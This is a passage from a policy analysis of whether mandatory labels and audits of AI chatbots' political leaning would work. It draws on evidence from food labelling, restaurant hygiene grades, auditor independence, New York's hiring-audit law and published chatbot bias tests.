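The people who run an AI company might respond to disclosure as advisers do, even though the model itself won't exaggerate because of a label on a website. Engineers could decide that the label is enough and leave an accidental leaning uncorrected. A company that deliberately slants its model's answers, and expects users to discount them, has a reason to slant them further. The disclosure exception in Executive Order 14319 formally permits such slanting when it is disclosed.

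Researchers could check for this fairly cheaply by running the same paired-prompt test on a company's models for a few months before and after it starts to disclose. They could then compare the change with that of rivals that disclose nothing. Agarwal and colleagues used business credit cards as a similar comparison group.

The finding that clients discount too little is harder to apply to AI models' political leanings. The jar has a true value, so anyone can calculate how much the client should have discounted the advice, but there is no correct discount for an answer about which tenants deserve protection. Economists do largely agree on the claims in DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment, and there, readers who saw a directional notice arguably discounted the chatbot's answers too much.

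In another effect, reported from six experiments in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure*, disclosure could lower clients' trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because clients felt obliged to serve the adviser's interests. This probably matters less for chatbots, since few people would feel as awkward ignoring one as they can when turning down a doctor who has just admitted to a financial stake.

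Later work qualifies these results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether disclosure helps, and that some suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms soften the harm. Cain, who also worked on the original study, remains sceptical. He and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This criticism applies fairly well to the chatbot studies, because the warning that worked in Orchinik and Rand's study raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation.

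Competition may also restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Reputation works best when customers eventually learn the truth, as when a client can count the coins and drop a dishonest adviser. AI companies also compete, but a user who gets a one-sided answer about rent control may never find out that it was one-sided.

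### Whether users would switch chatbots

The best sign in finance that published information can send customers elsewhere comes from the consumer complaints about banks that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published since 2013. Dou and Roh, of New York University and McGill University, found that after publication began, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more mortgage complaints in the local market. The effect was stronger where complaints were more severe, lenders competed more and consumers were more sophisticated.

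This is encouraging for a public register of chatbot scores, especially as users have many chatbots to choose from. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people prefer banks with fewer complaints, whereas a score of −2 would put off some users and attract others. The result also suggests that a register would mainly help people who are already well informed.

Users would also have to weigh a chatbot's political leaning against other things they want, such as accuracy, speed, price and privacy. ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a joint review by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, cites experiments in which people became strikingly bad at telling good deals from bad ones once they had to weigh more than two or three features. Numerate and educated people did only slightly better. The regulators conclude that disclosure is necessary but often not enough, and that it sometimes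 backfires, for example by increasing trust in advisers with conflicts of interest. They still think it can help journalists and competitors put pressure on firms.

Political labels could lead many users to switch chatbots without changing any company's total number of users. Suppose two chatbots, one leaning left and one leaning right, each have 500 liberal and 500 conservative users. After both add labels, 50 conservatives switch to the right-leaning chatbot and 50 liberals switch to the left-leaning one. Each company still has 1,000 users, but 550 of them now share its model's leaning, up from 500. If this happened repeatedly over a few years, many people would end up with a chatbot that seldom challenges them.

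To detect such movement, researchers need records of the same people's use of several chatbots. A provider can see that a customer has left but not where the customer went. Seira and colleagues used credit bureau data, which showed when people opened cards at other banks. No such bureau tracks chatbot use, so researchers would have to recruit volunteers to share their browser and phone records. They would first ask about each person's politics, then show a randomly chosen half a notice saying which way the chatbot leans whenever they asked it a political question.

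The main outcome should be which chatbot people use for political questions, because someone might keep using one chatbot for recipes but ask another about rent control. The researchers would also need to test the political leaning of every chatbot in the trial themselves. Disclosure would reward balanced models, as its advocates hope, if conservatives who leave a left-leaning model mostly move to a more balanced one, but it would sort people by party if they mostly move to a right-leaning one.

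The trial would have to be large. In the Mexican sample, customers closed 2.6% of accounts in about five months. If a similar share of chatbot users moved their political questions to another chatbot without seeing a notice, researchers would need roughly 4,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.6% among those who saw one. Testing Democrats and Republicans separately would require four groups, or about 19,000 people. The trial should also run for at least six months, because a rise in switching in the first few weeks could fade as quickly as the effects of the Mexican bank's letters did.

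## When short labels work, and on whom

Short labels change what people buy mainly when they reveal something surprising that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as the calories in a breakfast cereal that shoppers thought was healthy. Labels on news and AI-written text have had much weaker effects, and a label for a chatbot's political leaning is more like those. A label can also lead a company to change its product, which benefits even customers who never read the label. So if a country eats less sugar after a labelling law, people may have switched to other cereals, or they may be eating the same cereals made to new recipes.

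### Calorie counts and warnings

The strictest evidence on buyers comes from calorie counts on menus and packaging. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, a review for the health research organisation Cochrane, pooled 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. People who saw calorie counts chose 11 fewer calories (1.8%) in a 600-calorie meal, and the reviewers have high confidence in that figure. People may also eat less when they see the counts. The reduction was 5.9% across eight studies, but most of these were short and took place in laboratories.

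Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) describes a review of 60 studies, many of them not randomised. Food labels of all kinds cut calorie intake by 6.6% and raised vegetable consumption by 13.5%, but did not significantly change how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grains people ate.

A calorie label on a menu is easier to act on than a notice about a model's political leaning. Diners see the calorie count before they order, the alternatives are a line or two away, and most people who care about calories want fewer of them. If calorie labels change what people choose by about 2% under these conditions, a leaning score in the corner of a chat window will probably change what users do by less.

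Labels that interpret the number seem to work better. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a review that pooled 134 studies, found that traffic-light colours multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5 and nutrient warnings by 3.6. If 20 in 100 shoppers would have picked the healthier product without a label, about 27 would do so with traffic lights and 47 with warnings.

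For political labels, this conflicts with the legal position, since a bare count is easier to defend in court than "leans left".

### Restaurant grades and a disputed result

Fung and colleagues' model of a well-placed disclosure was the hygiene grade on the doors of Los Angeles restaurants. The county introduced the cards in January 1998, two months after a television report showed filthy kitchens filmed with hidden cameras. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects:

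- Inspection scores rose by 5.3% where restaurants had to post the card.
- Revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had made no difference to its revenue.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The hospital result mattered most, because higher scores could mean that inspectors had become more lenient. If fewer people were getting ill, kitchens had presumably become cleaner. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the local debates they examined. The three researchers had relied on it themselves when planning a trial of grades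 in Seattle, until they looked at more data.

Jin and Leslie's hospital records began in 1995. Ho and colleagues went back to 1983 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the original study period, probably caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single large farm. Illness then fell across the whole region. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Because the original study compared Los Angeles with all of the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had largely missed, the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues found about the same "effect" when they applied the original method to the other southern counties, none of which changed its grading policy in those years.

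They also found a fault in Jin and Leslie's statistical model, which used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. The model assumed that, outside Los Angeles, these illnesses and food-borne ones followed the same trend, although one group was rising and the other falling. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison area, the original model gives a fall in admissions of about 24%. Letting the two trends differ changes the estimate to a rise of about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

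Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They showed that admissions fell more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak is a better explanation, because salmonella cases in Los Angeles started falling in 1995, three years before the first grade card, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers.

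Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two results, so the evidence that diners prefer A-grade restaurants still stands. But without the fall in illness, the higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable.

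A political score could mislead in the same way. Scores could improve after a mandate because the models became more balanced or because the graders became more generous. A regulator would need a second measure that didn't count toward the label, such as blind ratings by readers from both parties, to tell which had happened.

More recent evidence supports putting hygiene information where people make decisions. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the review site Yelp that posted hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Posting the scores cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants compared with the others. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert were less likely to get another.

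### Chile's cereals

Chile's food law is the best case for studying buyers and producers together. From June 2016, manufacturers had to print a warning on the front of any packaged food with more than 350 calories or 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams, with similar limits for salt and saturated fat. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, followed the cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers. Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to the others and stayed down until the data ended almost two years later. This is a large effect for a label, but it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4, well below the 3.6 that the review of labelling studies found for nutrient warnings.

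Almost all of the lasting change came from warnings that surprised people. Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina to guess the contents of each cereal without labels. People were good at ranking cereals by sugar but poor at ranking them by calories. When a warning appeared on a cereal that people had believed was low in calories, sales fell by about 40% and didn't recover. Sales of cereals they already thought were fattening dipped after a warning but were back to normal within six months.

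A "leans left" label on ChatGPT would resemble the second kind of warning for many users, since readers in the 2025 study of perceived slant already rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning. The same label on xAI's models, which came second, would probably surprise more customers. A label for a single topic could also tell users something new when a model's leaning on that topic differs from its overall leaning.

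Manufacturers also changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, eight of them only barely. For sugar, nine of 27 cereals dropped below the limit, six of them by no more than 2.5 grams. Across the market, sugar content fell by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%. Barahona and colleagues estimate that the labels were worth 1.8% of cereal spending to consumers, but would have been worth 1.1% if companies had not adjusted their recipes and prices.

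In *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (2024), Barahona, Otero and colleagues extended the analysis to other foods and found that Chileans reduced their sugar intake by 9% and calories by 6%. People switched to a different cereal or yoghurt but didn't give up the category. If chatbot users behave similarly, some might switch to a rival because of a political label, but many are unlikely to go back to newspapers.

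### Which changes producers make

Companies respond most to labels when the change is easy to make. In the review that Tufts University describes, labelling was followed by a 64.3% cut in trans fat and an 8.9% cut in sodium. Calories, saturated fat and fibre did not change significantly. Trans fat and sodium are mostly additives, which a manufacturer can remove without redesigning the food. Labels may not account for all of the fall in trans fat, since some governments were also restricting it in those years.

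A political leaning that comes from a system prompt is like a food additive, because the company can remove it in an afternoon. A leaning learned from billions of web pages is more like the fat in cheese, and reducing it takes retraining and may affect the model's other answers. A mandate would therefore probably affect deliberate steering fastest.

The reviews disagree about whether a label's design affects how producers respond. The Tufts team found no consistent difference between types of label, or between voluntary and mandatory ones. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) reviewed 39 articles and found that labels with an intuitive message led companies to change their recipes, while numbers without guidance did not. It also found that mandatory labels had larger and more consistent effects. The later review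 is the better guide here, because the studies in the Tufts review stopped in 2014, before Chile's law took effect. Its findings suggest that a company would work harder to avoid the words "leans left" than to improve a score from −2.3 to −1.9.

### What a threshold would do to a political score

A regulator could copy Chile and require a warning only above a set limit. Suppose a test has 1,000 matched pairs of requests, and a model must carry the words "leans left" if the pairs where it answers the left-wing request more fully outnumber those where it answers the right-wing one more fully by over 50. The invented model from earlier favours the left in 140 pairs and the right in 60, a margin of 80. Its maker could avoid the warning by evening up 30 of the pairs that favour the left, and the rule would give it no reason to reduce the remaining margin of 50.

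The company could do this by training the model to give landlords' and tenants' arguments equal space whenever someone asks about housing, which would benefit even users who had never heard of the test. But it might be cheaper to train the model on the test's own questions until 30 of those answers came out even, while its answers to everyone else's questions stayed the same.

A political test covers only a sample of the answers a model might give, so a company can change those answers and leave the rest alone. A cereal maker can't do this as easily. If it cuts a cereal from 360 calories to 349, buyers do get fewer calories, and a laboratory can check any box on the shelf.

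The remedy is to keep some questions secret. A model trained only on the published pairs would still have a margin of about 80 on 1,000 new pairs. If its true margin were 50, a margin that high would occur by chance in only about one test in a hundred.

A model close to the limit could also pass by chance. A model with a true margin of 60 should carry the warning, but it would pass about 24% of the time if each test used a fresh set of pairs. A company that could run the test five times and submit its best result would have a 74% chance of avoiding the warning. The rules would have to allow only one official attempt or average several.

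Barahona and colleagues calculate that a regulator who considers only shoppers should set the limit where the label is most informative, but one who also considers recipes should set it lower, so that companies change their products more. In their model, the lower limit reduces sugar intake by an additional 38%. Political tests are probably too noisy for a regulator to follow this advice. The evidence supports two or three broad bands at most, and a very strict limit would attach warnings to models that differed from their rivals only by chance.

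Any limit also hides differences below it. If the rule applied in both directions, a model with a margin of 50 pairs towards the left and one with a margin of 50 towards the right would both go unlabelled, although they differ by 100 pairs. Interviews with Chilean shoppers suggested they hadn't realised that unlabelled products might be just under the limit. Chatbot users could easily assume that an unlabelled model was neutral.

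### Labels on news and AI-written text

Labels on information are closer to a political notice, and their record is poor. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a green shield beside reliable news sites and a red one beside unreliable ones. The shields appear in search results and social feeds, so people see them before they click. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install the extension. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968.

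After about three weeks, the labels had made no detectable difference to the quality of the news people read, their trust in the media or their belief in popular false stories. The experiment was large enough to detect effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the last week, 80% of the group still had the extension running, so most of them could still see the labels.

Most participants had little room to improve, since more than 65% hadn't visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth who read the least reliable news, the average reliability of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were on and by 8.6% in the two weeks after they were switched off. These people may have learned which sites to avoid. But Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance and looked at ten groups, so the result needs repeating before anyone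 relies on it.

If the result holds up, labels mainly help people whose habits are furthest from what the label recommends. Among chatbot users, these might be people who get most of their political information from one strongly slanted model. But they may have chosen the model for its slant, in which case the label would only confirm their choice.

Social platforms have labelled government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's and China's state broadcasters. *Look who's watching* (2021) studied how users engaged with such outlets and concluded that platforms shouldn't expect a label to affect everyone alike, because audiences differ in ideology. The label tells readers who controls the outlet, and they decide whether that is a reason to distrust it. A label disclosing a chatbot's political leaning would divide readers even more predictably.

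Labelling a text as AI-written has almost no effect on how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human expert, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those told that an AI had written the message, 94.6% believed it, yet their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points either way.

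The word "expert" may have helped the AI, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results, including an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments attributed to humans. In the British chatbot experiment, however, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out an effect of the plain AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction, which is consistent with the findings of Gallegos and colleagues.

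A label's effect seems to depend on what it reveals. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels about how someone produced a post from labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but only the second kind, alone or combined with the first, was well suited to discouraging people from sharing them. "Leans left" falls between the two because it describes the product and hints at a risk, but doesn't show that a given answer is misleading.

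### Side effects on everything without a label

When only some items carry a warning, people trust the others more. This is called the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that it persists even after people learn how the labelling works. In a related experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, labelling AI-generated images made participants more willing to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims paired with labelled AI images.

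With chatbots, the unlabelled items would include small models outside the mandate, topics nobody had tested, and apps built on a labelled model but sold under another name. A notice only on housing answers could make the same model's answers on policing seem more trustworthy, whether or not they were.

Labelling everything creates a different problem, because a label seems to need a contrast. The *EEG and Eye-Tracking* paper describes another experiment, in which readers saw identical Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Being told that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. About 60% of the cereals in Chile got a warning, which left plenty without one. But most leading chatbots lean somewhat left on most tests, so nearly all of them might carry the same label, which would soon become boilerplate.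 A label such as "further left than most competitors" would keep the contrast.

Labels might also teach people to recognise slant themselves. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) reports two experiments, with 470 and 846 participants, in which people read news with the biased passages marked and then looked for bias in unmarked articles on new topics. Marks made by human annotators had larger effects than machine-made ones. A control group that saw no marks also improved slightly, so practice explains part of the gain. These labels marked particular words, which a score for a whole model can't do. A chatbot could similarly highlight the sentence in its rent-control answer that calls a rent cap "tenant protection", but it would need a reliable way to find such phrases in its own writing.

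### How a political label compares

The successful labels share several features, and a political label has only some of them.

| Condition | Best evidence | Does a political-leaning label meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The label is short and interprets the result | Nutrient warnings in labelling studies | Yes for "leans left", no for a raw count |
| People see it when they choose | Hygiene scores and alerts on Yelp | Partly. A notice beside an answer arrives after the user has picked the chatbot |
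| Alternatives are easy to reach | Unlabelled cereals on the same shelf | Partly. Rivals are a click away, but most lean the same way |
| The information is new | The lasting 40% fall for cereals that people thought were low in calories | Seldom for well-known models, more often for single topics |
| The producer can change the product and can't easily fake it | Chilean recipes, trans fat | Partly. Prompts are easy to change, but so are answers to a published test |
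| People agree which direction is better | Calories, hygiene | No |

The last condition matters most, because it also determines how companies respond. Cereal makers changed their recipes because a warning drove away customers. With a "leans left" label, a chatbot could lose some conservatives and gain as many liberals, and then the company would have no commercial reason to change the model. A company that sells a partisan chatbot might even advertise the label. The label would mainly put pressure on companies that want customers from both parties or contracts from whichever party is in power.

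People would come closer to agreeing on which results are better if a label measured uneven treatment. It could read "One side got a fuller answer in 200 of 1,000 tests", and a lower number would be better for anyone who wants both sides treated alike. Companies would have the same reason to improve whether their models leaned left or right, and a clearer reason than other labels would give them. But this label may be less useful to readers, because it wouldn't tell them which way to correct an answer about rent control.

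## Audits and independent evaluations compared with disclosure

A label such as "One side got a fuller answer in 200 of 1,000 tests" is only as reliable as whoever ran the tests. In an experiment at Indian factories, auditors reported far more honestly once the companies they examined could no longer choose or pay them. Chatbots are easier to examine than factories because outsiders can question them without permission, and by late 2026 many were doing so. But several of the best-known tests used a developer interface, which may not give the answers ordinary users get. There is also little proof that the scores make companies change their models.

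### Three ways to get a score

Suppose a city wants to put a chatbot on its library computers and wants to know how the chatbot handles contested questions such as rent control. The city could read the company's own results, ask for a report from an auditor the company has hired, or look up what a newspaper or university found.

| | Company tests itself | Company hires an auditor | Outsiders test without permission |
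|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The company | The auditor and the company, within any limits the law sets | The outsiders |
| Who pays | The company | The company | A newspaper, university, donor, campaign group or business |
| Who sees the result | Anyone, if the company publishes it | The company first, then the public if the company posts the report | Anyone, if the outsiders think it worth publishing |
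| What follows from a bad result | The company fixes the model, changes the test or says nothing | The company fixes the model, finds another auditor or keeps the report private | Bad publicity, and usually an argument about the method |

A company can run a large test on its own product, but readers have to take much of it on trust. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its newest Claude models scored 99% for even-handedness, compared with 94% and 95% for the two it had tested a year earlier. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) found no number of pairs, named grader or margin of error for the new score in the pages it checked.

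The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, then tested two of the models on 36 matched pairs of its own. A judge from outside Anthropic rated the answers even-handed in 34 to 36 of the pairs. A test this small can't confirm a figure as precise as 99%, because a model with a true rate of 92% would get a perfect score on 36 pairs about one time in twenty. Small outside tests can expose a badly slanted model but can't distinguish a good model from a very good one.

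### Auditors who depend on their clients

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. An audit firm can examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

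Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The new arrangement had four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked for it at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
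- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the measurements, with a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time were more truthful at the plants that didn't pay them, so the improvement was not only due to dishonest audit firms dropping out.

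The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

A regulator could copy this for chatbots by charging large developers a fee, drawing an auditor at random for each model and having a second team check the grading. Checking would be easier than in Gujarat because nobody would have to visit a factory. The invented model from earlier favoured the left in 140 of 1,000 pairs and the right in 60. A dishonest auditor could mark 40 of the 140 as even, which would cut the margin from 80 to 40 and bring the model under a warning limit of 50.

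If an auditor falsely marked 40 of 1,000 pairs in the company's favour, regrading a random 200 would turn up about eight of the false marks. Human graders disagree on about 15% of pairs, so those eight could get lost among some 30 honest disagreements. Regrading all 1,000 would expose the auditor, because the honest disagreements should mostly cancel out and the false marks would not.

The fall in pollution is harder to reproduce than the honest reporting. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a factory that broke a legal limit. No such limit exists for political leaning, and an American law that punished a company because its model leaned left would face severe First Amendment objections. The pressure to change would have to come from customers instead, and they don't agree on which way a model should lean.

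### New York's missing audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for race and sex bias. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

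The auditor's main measure is an impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

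Nobody knows how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

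Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which made the software look fair. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. These clients had a reason not to post, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city's fine started at $500.

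The reports were of little use to applicants either. None explained the numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and the students often clicked through more than a dozen pages without finding anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) identifies a further weakness, which is that the law does not require employers to act on disparities that audits find.

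Enforcement didn't make up for these gaps. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

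A law on political audits could avoid several of these failures. It could cover every chatbot above a set number of monthly users, so that companies couldn't exempt themselves. It could require companies to list each audit in a single public register before it begins and publish the report there, so that anyone could see which audits went unpublished. It should also put the duty on the developer. New York put it on employers, most of whom rent their software and can't see how it works.

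The law would need to specify the test too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) criticises New York for leaving auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If auditors had that much freedom, a company could keep hiring whichever one's method made its model look balanced.

Even a well-drafted law could unintentionally lead companies to avoid audits by restricting how their software is used. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. A chatbot company might similarly have its model decline political questions wherever audits were compulsory.

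### Outsiders who already test chatbots

Outsiders can test models for political leaning whether or not the company cooperates, so missing audits aren't the problem here that they are in New York. Lott's *Tracking AI* publishes the most frequent scores, giving chatbots the questions from the Political Compass, a long-established online quiz, every day. Lott, a television producer, paid for the site personally and hopes it will help people switch chatbots and prompt companies to correct extreme models.

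Daily testing catches changes that an annual audit would miss, but it has the same weaknesses as forced-choice quizzes. If a chatbot keeps refusing a question, the site bases the score on the chatbot's last answer and marks the refusal. So a company could stop its model from taking sides, and the model would still have its old score.

Businesses publish scores as well. Trakkr's *Political bias in AI* mapped six models in June 2026 from about 4,400 answers. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation, announced a political benchmark in *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) and called it the first independent framework for measuring political bias in AI models. Several university teams had already published such tests, so that claim is better read as advertising. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact describes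 an alternative it is building, a benchmark that anyone can inspect.

Newspapers and universities mostly publish one-off results, and these can look contradictory. In the Washington Post test of political bias that Kevin Schaul described in June 2026, a reporter sorted short answers by whether they gave left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that gave only the left-wing side:

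| Model | Only left-wing arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya's result is the most surprising, because Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles. Gab would presumably have labeled Arya conservative, the opposite of what the Post found.

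Four months later, a design studio called Convovo asked newer models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays the results from TechCrunch. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. Local voters' partisan leanings had only a limited effect. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

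Yet GPT looked neutral in a much larger test published the same week. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, and that only Grok stood out, especially on migration, crime and gender.

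These results can all be right, since the tests covered different countries, model versions and tasks. They also show how much outside evaluators can affect the findings by choosing the test. A city that wants a chatbot to help library visitors write letters should give more weight to the Swedish method, but Convovo's matters more if visitors are likely to ask how to vote.

### The dispute over access

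Companies often reply that outsiders have tested the wrong thing. OpenAI said that Convovo's use of the developer interface didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Post also used developer access, and neither OpenAI nor Google could reproduce the one-sided answers it found. Anthropic objected that the test wasn't typical of how people use Claude, which normally has more room for context.

Anthropic has a point, because the Post limited answers to 30 words. But Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain the results. The Post also published its code, so anyone can repeat the test, but outsiders would need a company's records to check its claim that it couldn't reproduce a result.

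Legislators could settle much of this argument by requiring large providers to let qualified outsiders run automated tests on the ordinary consumer version, with its usual system prompt and settings. The company would not have to say anything about its model's politics, so the rule should raise fewer First Amendment problems than a compulsory label. The tests would still not measure the effect of a user's personal history, unless volunteers let researchers test the volunteers' accounts.

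Governments can also get access to models as buyers, which is how the US General Services Administration secured its right to test them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* describes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, but those audits check compliance with the act and don't measure a model's political leaning. Burtell and Mahmood want Congress to make developers publish the results of tests for ideological neutrality. Their plan would give Americans more information than they get now, but the companies would do the testing themselves.

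### Whether companies respond

Companies have changed chatbots after public criticism, but it is hard to find a clear case of a published political score making a model less slanted. The earliest possible case came in February 2023, after academics and reporters had described a left-wing slant in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that some answers were politically biased and promised changes, including clearer instructions for the people who rate answers, according to The Washington Times (2023). But later studies kept finding the same slant.

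Brookings' *The politics of AI* reported that in mid-April of that year, ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. By early May, it would write both. OpenAI may have fixed the problem after it spread on social media, but chatbots also give different answers to the same request, so a test with a single poem isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI changed anything.

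Google acted more visibly in late 2025, when it withdrew its Gemma model from one of its products after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented criminal allegations against her. The complaint concerned a false statement of fact, which is much easier to prove than a slant, though Burtell and Mahmood count the episode as evidence of political bias. The complaint also came from a legislator who votes on laws that affect Google.

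Outside criticism may also push companies to start measuring their models' political bias. *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on 'bias' in ChatGPT* describes the company's 2025 test of political bias as the culmination of a years-long effort to answer complaints from conservatives. If so, critics helped produce a test that OpenAI can now use on every new model, which could matter more than any single correction.

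However, when Brookings tested seven chatbots after the change of power in Washington, only Grok had shifted significantly. Most of the models the Post tested still leaned left eleven months after Trump's order on "woke AI".

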